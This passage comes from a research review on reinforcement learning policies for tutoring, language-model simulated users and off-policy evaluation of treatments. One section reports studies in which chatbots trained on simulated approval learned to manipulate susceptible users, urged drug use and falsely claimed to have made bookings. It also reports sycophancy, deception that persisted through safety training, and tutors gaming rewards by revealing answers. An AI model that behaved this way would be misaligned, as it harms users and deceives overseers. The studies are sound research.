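In 21 of the 41 studies, a learned policy significantly outperformed every alternative. Ten found no significant difference, and in four others only the weaker students clearly benefited. This record is better than the fractions experiments alone would suggest, but it depends heavily on what the learned policies were compared with. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit, at least for weaker students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random choice or with other learned policies that had no record of working well. About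 a third of the studies that found no such benefit used comparisons this weak.

Random choice can be a reasonable way to teach. In vocabulary practice, it spaces out the repetitions of each word. But a reinforcement learning policy that beats random choice may still be no better than a good teacher or textbook. The published record may also be too favourable, because null results can go unreported. The second fractions experiment was unpublished until the review.

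The success of learned policies varied with the task. They beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies of vocabulary and similar material, where pupils learn separate pairs of items. They also had some success in choosing between types of activity, such as showing a worked example or setting a problem. They did worst at ordering content in which one topic depends on another, as in fractions. No study of that kind found a learned policy that beat all the alternatives.

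Vocabulary is also where simulation has the best record. Psychologists have studied forgetting since the nineteenth century, and a model can treat each word separately because learning the Spanish for "chair" has little effect on learning the Spanish for "table". Robert Lindsey and colleagues first tested their rule for personalised vocabulary review in simulations based on two different theories of memory, and it came close to the best possible schedule in both. In a trial with real students, published in 2014, their system then beat two reasonable schedules, one that spaced out the units and one that taught them in blocks.

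A good theory may even be more useful than a fit to data. In the only study where the learned policy lost, it used Atkinson's memory model, fitted to students' records. The policy that beat it used a more detailed theory of memory that accounted for how fast students answered, and its developers had not fitted it to data.

No theory of how pupils learn fractions is as precise as the theories of how people learn vocabulary. What a pupil gains from a problem about adding fractions may depend on many earlier problems. Vocabulary studies often recruited people who had never met the language, so the simulated starting point was close to the real one, whereas pupils are probably also learning fractions in ordinary lessons. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found that a learned policy was significantly better overall.

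### Learning from real pupils instead

Some of the clearest successes did not rely on a simulated pupil to judge the policy. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) considered players of Refraction, a game that teaches fractions, too hard to simulate, partly because nobody understands well what keeps a student engaged. They instead compared candidate policies using importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's results by giving more weight to past players whose sequences the new policy would have been likely to choose.

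They then tried the best policies on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy improved their measure of achievement by a statistically significant 32% over both random choice and a sequence designed by experts. Most studies in the 2019 review made weaker comparisons. However, the measure was based on how many levels players completed, so the result shows that students got further in the game but doesn't show that they understood fractions better.

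*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project, in which the policy makes a smaller decision. It covered six online science courses from the CK-12 Foundation, a non-profit publisher. When a student answers a question wrongly, the policy chooses one piece of help to show, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or some definitions, and the student tries again.

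For several months the system chose help at random. This produced records of more than 23 million choices, and the team could compare how students did on each question after each piece of help. On one question about cell membranes, 31% of students who got no help answered correctly at the second attempt. A paragraph from the lesson raised this to 77%, while one of the hints lowered it to 26%. Experts had written all the help but could not have known in advance which pieces would be useless.

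The learned policy is a *multi-armed bandit*. Unlike a contextual bandit, it ignores differences between students, so everyone who gets a given question wrong sees the same help. It maximises a score that combines success at the second attempt with an estimate of the student's ability over the whole practice session. Schmucker and colleagues trained it only on questions with at least 100 records for each piece of help.

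In the spring and summer of 2023, they compared the learned policy with randomly chosen help in more than 166,000 practice sessions. A session counted as successful if the student reached ten correct answers.

| Course | Second attempts correct, random help | Second attempts correct, learned policy | Successful sessions, random help | Successful sessions, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
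| Life science | 55.9% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Earth science | 59.3% | 65.8% | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Physical science | 55.2% | 62.6% | 50.9% | 53.5% |
| Chemistry | 54.7% | 59.2% | 58.1% | 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% | 56.8% | 47.5% | 48.6% |

Every figure improved, although the margins of error for successful physics sessions overlap. In biology, the share of unsuccessful sessions fell by about a ninth.

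The forecast from the records was also reasonably accurate. For biology, the predicted rise in correct second attempts was 11.3 percentage points, and the rise in the live test was 9.8. The two figures were calculated slightly differently, so they are only roughly comparable. The forecast needed little theory because students had already received every piece of help, at random, many times. The fractions team, by contrast, had to predict the effect of whole sequences that no pupil had followed.

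The number of records for each choice also matters. Schmucker and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which a bandit had an average of 6.5 records per piece of help and did only slightly better than random choice.

The learned policy's advantage over random help may overstate its advantage over a sensible rule. For biology questions that had a relevant paragraph, the team used its records to compare the learned policy with always showing the paragraph. The learned policy had a higher rate of correct second attempts (67.3% versus 61.5%), but the rates of successful sessions were nearly the same (84.0% versus 83.7%). The live test measured performance within a practice session, and many of the questions tested recall, so it does not show how much students remembered a month later.

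Personalising the help added almost nothing. Schmucker and colleagues tested whether giving each of about 7,500 pieces of help only to some students would beat giving everyone the single best choice. Doing so significantly improved second attempts for three of the pieces and estimated ability for one. The researchers suspect that differences between students would matter more for questions that require deeper understanding. But where one choice suits nearly everyone, a system does not need an accurate model of each student.

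Logs from existing tutors are more plentiful than randomised logs. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, use them to learn how difficult each student's exercises should be. They wanted to avoid relying on a student simulator because policies trained in one may not work for real students. In estimates from four datasets covering about 139,000 students, the learned policies consistently outperformed the existing ones.

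The study did not test the policies on students, and its estimates use information that a live tutor would lack. It estimates each student's ability from their complete record, including answers given after the exercise that the policy is choosing.

The reward can also favour exercises that weak students will usually fail. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right answer scores the difference in difficulty between that exercise and the easiest one in the collection. Girard and colleagues intend this to favour the hardest exercise that a student can still solve. In their simple model of ability, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(*a* − *x*)), where *x* is the student's ability and *a* is the difficulty. For a student whose ability is six units above the easiest exercise, the expected reward is highest for exercises they get right 79% of the time. For a student only one unit above it,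 the expected reward is highest for exercises they get right 36% of the time, so a policy that maximised this reward would have the weakest students fail nearly two exercises in three.

### A simulator for choosing the settings

A simulator can also have a smaller role, as in the test beds for HeartSteps and Oralytics. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), Ruan, Nie and colleagues describe an online story they built to teach children about volume. An automated guide answers each of the child's messages with a hint, a guiding question, general encouragement or a smiley face. The team used simulated children to choose the size of the neural network and other settings. They trained the policy itself on real children, updating it after every five.

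The tutoring policy's reward was mostly the child's improvement between two eight-question tests, with a small penalty for each hint and a small bonus when the child marked a reply as helpful. The designers penalized disengagement heavily, subtracting eight points if the child quit, which equals the largest possible improvement between the tests.

In the simulations, a small network could learn its policy from a couple of hundred simulated children. In the first study, which assigned 269 real children to the guide, the policy was still changing at the end. The simulator helped the team choose a workable design but underestimated how much experience the policy would need.

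Children with the guide improved by 0.85 questions on average, from 4.87 to 5.72, and a control group improved by 0.43, but the difference was not significant. A second study held the policy fixed and tested it on a new and more diverse group, with 17 children using the guide and 18 in the control group, and again found no significant difference on average. In both studies, the children with the lowest initial scores benefited most, and improved more than similar children in the control group.

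That pattern is encouraging, and it matches the benefit for weaker students in some of the older studies. But children who start with seven or eight right answers out of eight have almost no room to improve on this test. Also, the control group had neither the story nor a guide, so the studies cannot show how much of the benefit came from the learned policy. A guide that chose among the same four responses at random would have been a more informative comparison.

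## Language models playing patients, students and users

The simulated pupils described so far only answer questions rightly or wrongly, and the simulated app users only brush their teeth or walk. A system that holds conversations needs simulated people who can reply. Developers now mostly use a *simulated user*, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that they tell or train to play a patient, student or customer. *PSI-Bench* (2026) traces user simulators for dialogue systems back to the mid-1990s, before these models existed, when researchers already found real conversations expensive and hard to collect.

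### How developers make a simulated user

The quickest way to make a language model play a patient is to write a prompt. The prompt might describe a 58-year-old bus driver whose chest has felt tight since Tuesday, who is worried about missing work, and who mentions the pain in his arm only if asked. Such a description is called a *persona*. The model then writes the driver's messages, and the system under test responds to each one. According to *PatientHub* (2026), most patient simulators work from prompts. Some also keep a running record of the patient's state so that the character stays more consistent during a long conversation.

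The alternative is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on transcripts of real conversations, so that it gives a higher probability to what the real patient or pupil wrote next. Such transcripts are scarce in medicine. *PatientHub* names only one fine-tuned depression simulator.

Other designs separate what the character knows from what it writes. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks a maths problem into pieces of knowledge, some of which depend on others, and tracks which ones the simulated pupil has mastered. The pupil also has five traits, including perseverance and attention. At each turn, the system first chooses an intention, such as trying an answer, asking for help or going off task, and then puts it into words. The developer can therefore change a pupil's knowledge without changing its personality.

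Chang and colleagues train the tutor by having it talk to these simulated pupils. Another language model grades each complete conversation to supply the reward.

Developers can also use simulated users to test safety, by varying the users and looking for conversations that go wrong. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) does this for a program that helps people choose an antidepressant. Its simulated patients combine medical histories from real health records with five ways of writing (three levels of health literacy, a depressed style and an anxious style) and three kinds of behaviour (cooperative, distracted and combative). A language model then checks whether the program has understood the medical facts. The model agreed closely with human checkers overall, but less closely on facts that the test had deliberately distorted, where the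 human checkers also disagreed more with each other.

Both uses depend on the simulated user behaving like a person. There is reason to doubt this even without data, because companies train most of these models to be helpful, articulate assistants, and people asking for help are often not helpful or articulate.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The most thorough comparisons come from customer service. The benchmark τ-bench gives an assistant access to the mock database of a shop or an airline, and a simulated customer asks it to return a parcel or change a flight. The assistant succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then ran the same tasks with the same assistant and 31 simulators.

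The simulated customers wrote more than people did, and more politely. Of the messages from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulators also tended to supply order numbers and other details at the start. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while many simulators politely tried another approach.

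Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour by doubling the smaller of the simulator's rate and the human rate, then dividing by their sum. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3/(49 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. Their overall index averages four groups of these scores with two separate measures of how closely task success and ratings match. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

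These differences made the assistant look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A developer who used the simulator with the highest success rate would have seen a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, missing about two-fifths of the failures. With four models fine-tuned to imitate people, the assistant's success rate was lower than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models losing track of their instructions, not to realistic awkwardness.

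Developers can also train on ratings from simulated users, but these were too generous as well. On short rating scales, the OpenAI model GPT-5.1 rated the assistant 1.11 points higher than people did for seeming human, and 0.83 points higher for whether the customer would use it again. The benchmark's own check also disagreed with people. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they considered a third to be failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement may come from mistakes by the customers, who could not see the database, and from errors that other researchers have found in the benchmark's tasks.

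In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and each person worked on four shopping tasks with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The team chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the assistant never completed with a simulated customer to those it always did. The last column below gives the average gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated customers and with real people at the same level of difficulty.

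| Group | Tasks completed with real users | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
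| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects was statistically significant after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, but that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success did not differ significantly between countries. All the speakers of one dialect were White and all the speakers of the other were Black, so the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the wording of messages rather than from other differences between the groups.

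Part of the gap in every row arises because the team measured difficulty by running each task only five times with a simulated customer. A task that the assistant completes 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks were just hard. This cannot explain the difference between dialects, because both groups drew from the same 18 tasks.

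The choice of simulator also affected the measured success rate. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with one simulator and 75.9% with another. A difference that large could change which of two assistants a company chooses.

The evidence that better prompts help is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some of the worst-represented groups by telling the simulated customers to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on all their findings on how people differ from simulators. On 50 tasks, some behaviours became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

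Outside customer service, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, while people more often worked towards one step by step. The two sets of conversations were similar in usefulness and in whether they explored one topic in depth or several in turn. This comparison is less well controlled than the other two, because people and simulated users had different sets of tasks and partly different assistants.

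The people in all these studies were also playing a role, following a written task with no parcel of their own to return. A customer who has actually lost money may resemble the simulation even less.

### Pupils who rarely make the right mistake

A simulated pupil has to make the same kinds of mistakes as real pupils, because much of a tutor's job is finding and correcting mistakes. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using about 1,900 real online conversations between tutors and middle-school pupils about maths problems. They stopped each conversation just before a pupil's message, had a model write the message, and compared it with what the pupil had written.

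Prompted models were poor at imitating pupils in tutoring conversations. GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt chose the same kind of action as the pupil, such as answering or asking a question, 50% of the time. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on real conversations and then trained further to match pupils on several measures, did so 68% of the time. Real pupils wrote about four words per message, the fine-tuned model about two, and GPT-4.1 about eleven, even when given a sample conversation to imitate. Where one pupil wrote only "yes", a prompted model produced a correctly punctuated message thanking the tutor and stating which answer it would enter.

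The models were worst at reproducing pupils' mistakes. When the real pupil made an error, GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt made the same one 2% of the time, and the fine-tuned models did so 5% to 8% of the time. Even a prompt that included a summary of how the pupil behaved in that same conversation raised the figure only to 19%.

This test is demanding, because nobody could predict every message of a real twelve-year-old. A simulator could be useful without passing it, if it made the right errors at the right rate. But the prompted models failed that easier test too, because they answered correctly too often. A tutor trained with them rarely encounters confused pupils. The fine-tuned models had more realistic proportions of right and wrong answers, but their simulated pupils were too alike. None wrote at length or sounded helpless throughout, as some real children do.

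### Patients, and the public with a chatbot

Simulated patients can get the medical facts right and still be poor stand-ins for real ones. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared language models with people who act as patients for medical training, using transcripts about breathing problems. The clinical content was similar, but the models used a wider vocabulary and too few hesitations and fillers, and they expressed emotion differently. Because the people were also acting, the similarity in content does not show that either group resembles a frightened person who is short of breath.

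Developers can deliberately make simulated patients less articulate. In *VeriSim* (2026), the scores of several medical language models fell by about 15 to 22 points when the simulated patients communicated badly. One large model dropped from 78.4 to 62.8, and a small one from 64.2 to 41.8. Human judges rated the patients' realism 4.05 out of 5, which suggests that real people could plausibly talk this way. Because the rating doesn't show how many people do, the lower scores are a reason to worry about the models but can't be used to estimate their accuracy in a clinic.

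In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source.

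When given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The team read 30 of the conversations closely. According to a press release from the journal's publisher, Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbot sometimes gave them misleading or incorrect information. Users may therefore never give a model the kind of complete description on which it scores well.

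Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants, with instructions to use everyday words and keep messages short. These simulated participants named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, nearly twice the real success rate. The simulation showed that conversation would reduce accuracy, but it reproduced only a little over half of the fall from 94.9%. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports the same conclusion, that neither high benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do.

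A likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and can repeat any part of it. A person has to decide which symptoms matter, and may leave out a stiff neck because it seems unrelated to the headache. The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer chatbots may be better at asking about symptoms that people leave out. Testing this would require another trial with people, because the simulated participants did not correctly predict the results of this one.

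Simulated patients may also be least accurate for the patients who most need the test. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* tested whether models could predict how well patients understand the letters hospitals give them when they leave. The models were less reliable for groups whose members gave more varied answers. Their answers tended to resemble those of men, people with more education and people who seldom use health care. A hospital that relied on such a test might approve a letter that confuses its most frequent patients.

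### What a system learns from simulated approval

A system that trains with simulated users can learn to exploit errors in the simulation, as it can with other simulators. Realistic simulated users can cause a different problem if the reward is the user's approval, because some people approve of things that harm them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train chatbots for tasks including therapy-style conversation and booking travel, with approval from simulated users as the reward. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a recovering drug user to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week. A booking assistant learned to claim it had made bookings when it had not.

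In some experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. This can happen without anyone intending it. Manipulation wins approval from susceptible users but loses it with others, so a policy gets the most reward if it can use what users write to tell the two groups apart. A developer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36).

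The team also tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues wrote the susceptible users themselves, so the experiments show what happens if such people exist and the model is trained on their approval, but not how many real people would respond this way. A milder case involving real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In a small trial before release, users had seemed to like the new version.

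Standard training does not reliably remove deceptive behaviour. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which deception survived both safety training and training on human feedback. In one of these, Jiaxin Wen and others found that training a model on human approval made people more likely to accept its wrong answers but did not make it better at the tasks.

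A tutor can get a simulated pupil to solve the next problem quickly by giving away the answer. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding a tutor more for solved problems led it to reveal more solutions to simulated pupils, while putting more weight on good teaching meant that fewer pupils finished. Chang and colleagues therefore grade the tutor separately on not revealing the answer. After training, their tutor's score on this measure rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, as judged by a language model that was not used in the training.

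That result shows that developers can correct a fault they have thought of, but not that pupils learn more. Most studies don't measure this. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, for example by having experts or another model grade the replies, but only 34 measured any later result for the learner or the task.

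### A simulator trained on real learners

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better training partner in *StudentSim*. They first trained a small language model on records pooled from many learners, because each person had too few records alone. In the English-writing data, for example, half the learners had written three essays or fewer. They then made a separate copy of the model for each of 60 people (30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students) and trained it further on that person's records.

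Yang and colleagues measured two things. The first, *fidelity*, is how well the simulator reproduces what the person did without help. In chess, StudentSim predicted the player's next move 51.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for Maia2, a program designed to predict human chess moves, and 23.2% for GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model that received a description of the player. The fairest comparison is with Maia2, because StudentSim's prompt included Maia2's list of likely moves and GPT-5.4's prompt did not.

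In maths, the simulator picked the student's actual answer from four options 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.4. The students had answered correctly in 70.6% of these cases, so a rule that always picked the correct answer would have scored higher than either model. That rule would be useless as a simulated student because it would never make a mistake, but its higher score shows that the simulators are still far from reliably predicting when a particular student will go wrong.

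The other measure, *responsiveness*, is how often the simulator corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's advice. StudentSim did so in 90.7% of chess cases and 91.8% of maths cases. These figures do not describe real learners, because responses were scored against a chess engine's best move or the right answer to the maths problem, not against what the player or student did next. A simulated student who took every hint perfectly would therefore score 100%. The real learners never saw the advice, which a language model wrote after they had made their mistakes.

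Real students are probably harder to teach. In the online biology course described earlier, students who got the best available help answered correctly on the second attempt 68.3% of the time. The subject and the help were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they give reason to suspect that the simulated students learn too easily. Yang and colleagues chose this measure because training a tutor requires a signal that its advice points students in the right direction, and records of real responses to each piece of advice would be expensive to collect.

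The researchers then used the simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a bad move, the simulated player chooses again, and the reward depends on how much better the new move is. For comparison, they trained a second tutor with GPT-5.4 as the simulated player and used a third that had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive chess players, who did not know which tutor was which, gave 74 sets of ratings of the tutors.

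| Chess tutor | Replies with no seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to a student who prefers questions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the player | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim was clearly the best of the three, but its reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 version lacked. One penalised comments that misdescribed the board, and the other favoured teaching by asking questions. These parts correspond closely to the first and third columns, where the gains are largest. Guidance quality is the more independent measure, and there the advantage over the GPT-5.4 version was 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra parts also depend on the simulator, because they use its internal activity,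 which isn't available for a closed model such as GPT-5.4. That is a practical advantage of an open simulator, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the advantage of more realistic students.

The tutor trained against a prompted GPT-5.4 made serious errors in only three more replies out of 74 than the tutor with no reinforcement learning. The gap was larger among the three strongest raters, who found no serious errors in 56.7% of the first tutor's replies, compared with 70.0% of the second's. This is some evidence that training against a prompted model can make a tutor worse.

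The tutor used the pooled simulator, not the individual copies, so the experiment did not test tutoring tailored to one person. The ratings show that good players preferred the tutor's comments, but Yang and colleagues leave its effect on students to a later study.

### Predicting averages, and why that is not enough

Language models have been much better at predicting how groups of people answer surveys. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 American survey experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total. In such an experiment, some people read one message, others read another, and everyone then answers the same questions. GPT-4's predictions of the differences between the groups had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual differences. The correlation was about as high for unpublished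 studies, so the accuracy did not come simply from memorized training data.

Interviews can improve a language model's predictions about individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer a standard social survey as each of them. People do not always give the same answers twice, so the team compared the model's accuracy with how well participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The model was 85% as accurate.

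There is also an example from public health. Martinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agent Simulation for Maternal Health Interventions*, used language models to play mothers in a programme that sends recorded health messages by phone. The models predicted whether a mother would listen to the messages, with and without a call from a health worker. Combining several models gave better predictions than using one, and the disagreement between repeated predictions gave a measure of uncertainty. A programme with few records could use such forecasts to decide which ideas deserve a trial. (A later section describes a field trial with real mothers.)

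These are good reasons to use simulated people to choose between messages or plan a study, but they don't make it safe to train a policy on simulated people. A survey experiment usually measures one response to one message, soon after people read it, so it doesn't test whether a model can predict how people respond to a policy that acts on them repeatedly. Correlation also misses errors in the size of effects. If a model predicts every effect at twice its real size, the correlation is still perfect, but a developer weighing a small benefit against a small harm could easily make the wrong choice.

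An accurate average can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the assistant's success rate with simulated customers was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so it averaged 50%. With real speakers of Standard American English, the average was 50.6%. But for tasks of a given difficulty, the simulated success rate was off by 11.7 percentage points on average, too low for some and too high for others. Training would tend to exploit the overestimates.

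Rare crises hardly affect an average. Suppose one user in a thousand is in danger, and everyone rates the assistant from 1 to 5. If a simulator predicts that this user will give a 5 when the real rating would be 1, the average changes by 0.004. Comparing averages will not detect the mistake, even though this conversation matters most. Researchers also have few real transcripts of such conversations to check a simulator against, and they cannot ethically create more by putting people in danger.

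### What a test with simulated users can establish

If an assistant gives dangerous advice in reply to a simulated patient's message, it can give the same advice to a person who writes the same message. The developer can then check whether people write such messages and how often. The combative and distracted simulated patients in the antidepressant test are therefore useful, even if few real patients behave like them.

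The failures found in simulation may still be a misleading sample. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The assistant alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the real ones. The real failures usually occurred because the user misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. A team that worked only from the simulated failures would focus on the assistant's own mistakes and neglect its ability to cope with confused customers.

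A low failure rate is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how often each kind of message occurs. Suppose people thinking of suicide sometimes tell a health chatbot directly and sometimes only hint at it. The chatbot responds badly to one direct statement in a thousand and to one hint in five. If simulated users hint 1% of the time, the failure rate in the test is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%. If real people hint half the time, the true rate is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10%.

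Data from people can partly correct this. If the developer learns from real conversations that half of these users hint, they can reweight the same simulated results to get the correct 10%. This works only if simulated hints are similar enough to real ones that the chatbot misses both equally often, and if the developer has thought of hints at all.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulated users to compare many versions of an assistant, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For a shopping assistant, this check takes some money and a few hours of volunteers' time. For a medical or teaching system, volunteers can act out written scenarios, as they did in Bean and colleagues' study, but only a trial with patients or pupils can measure whether anyone's health or learning improves.

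## Treatment policies judged from patient records

Hospitals record how doctors treat patients and how those patients fare. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate how an untried treatment policy would have performed. It is the main alternative to a simulator, and it is most appealing in places like intensive care, where trying out a bad policy could kill someone. In its simplest form, it needs no model of how patients respond, because the outcomes come from real patients. But it works only if doctors sometimes did what the new policy would do and the records include their reasons.

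### Giving some patients more weight than others

Importance sampling, which was used to compare policies on past players of the fractions game described earlier, also works for treatments. Suppose doctors give a certain kind of patient drug A with probability 0.8 and drug B with probability 0.2. Of 100 such patients, 60 of the 80 on drug A survive, and so do 16 of the 20 on drug B. To estimate how many would survive under a new policy that gives each drug half the time, the analyst counts each patient on drug A as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 patients and each patient on drug B as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 patients. The estimate is 0.625 × 60 + 2.5 × 16 = 77.5 survivors, compared with the 76 who actually survived.

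When treatment involves several decisions, the weights multiply. At each decision, let *n* be the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received, and *d* the probability that the doctors would choose it. A patient's weight is

*w* = (*n*₁/*d*₁) × (*n*₂/*d*₂) × (*n*₃/*d*₃) × …

with one factor for each decision. If *G* is the patient's total discounted reward and there are *N* patients, the estimated value of the new policy is

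*V* = (*w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*G*ₙ)/*N*

where the subscripts now number the patients. This estimate is right on average if the doctors' probabilities are correct and the records have coverage of everything the new policy would do. However, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warn that it can vary wildly from one sample of patients to the next.

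### Why long treatments defeat the method

Suppose doctors choose between two options at random each time, and the new policy never randomizes. A patient's record can help evaluate the policy only if the doctors happened to choose the policy's option at every decision. Over ten decisions, that happens in about 1 in 1,024 records (2¹⁰), so each matching patient has to represent 1,024 people. Over 20 decisions, it happens in about 1 in a million. A hospital with 5,000 records would therefore have about five usable records for a ten-decision policy and almost certainly none for a 20-decision policy.

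Far more patient records match a policy that is close to existing practice. If doctors choose the policy's option 90% of the time at each decision, about 35% of records match it over ten decisions and 12% over 20. The method is therefore most reliable for policies that would change practice least.

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This prevents impossible results, such as a survival rate of 300%, but introduces some bias. If only one record matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome. A useful check is the *effective sample size*, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one patient in 1,000 has a weight of 100 and the rest have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is about four.

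With ordinary hospital records, the analyst also has to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each action, and small errors in these estimates multiply too. If doctors choose an action 60% of the time but the analyst estimates 50%, a patient who received it ten times in a row gets a weight about six times too large (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. It starts with the model's prediction of how the new policy would perform, then corrects that prediction using the model's weighted errors on real patients. Only one of the two needs to be right, because a correct model's errors average out to zero even when the weights are wrong, and correct weights remove the model's bias. The estimate also usually varies less than one from importance sampling alone. But the correction still depends on the patients whose treatment resembled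 the new policy, and over a long treatment there may be hardly any.

Real records can't show how accurate these estimates are, because nobody knows how the untried policy would have done. In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) tested this kind of estimate on simulated patients. They invented eight diseases with hidden stages and 16 possible treatments, ran a simulated clinical trial for each disease, and trained several policies on the results. They then estimated each policy's score from 131,072 further simulated patients and compared the estimate with the policy's true score. The table gives the typical error for a policy that imitated the trial's choices and for the best policy they trained.

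| Method of estimation | Error for the imitating policy | Error for the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 10.7 |
| A model that predicts outcomes | 12.3 | 106.4 |

On one of the diseases, the imitating policy's true score was about 24 points and the best policy's was about 79, so an error of 38 points could hide most of the difference between them. Hargrave and colleagues did not test doubly robust estimation. Their test also favored the methods it evaluated by using 131,072 patients, since few medical studies have nearly that many.

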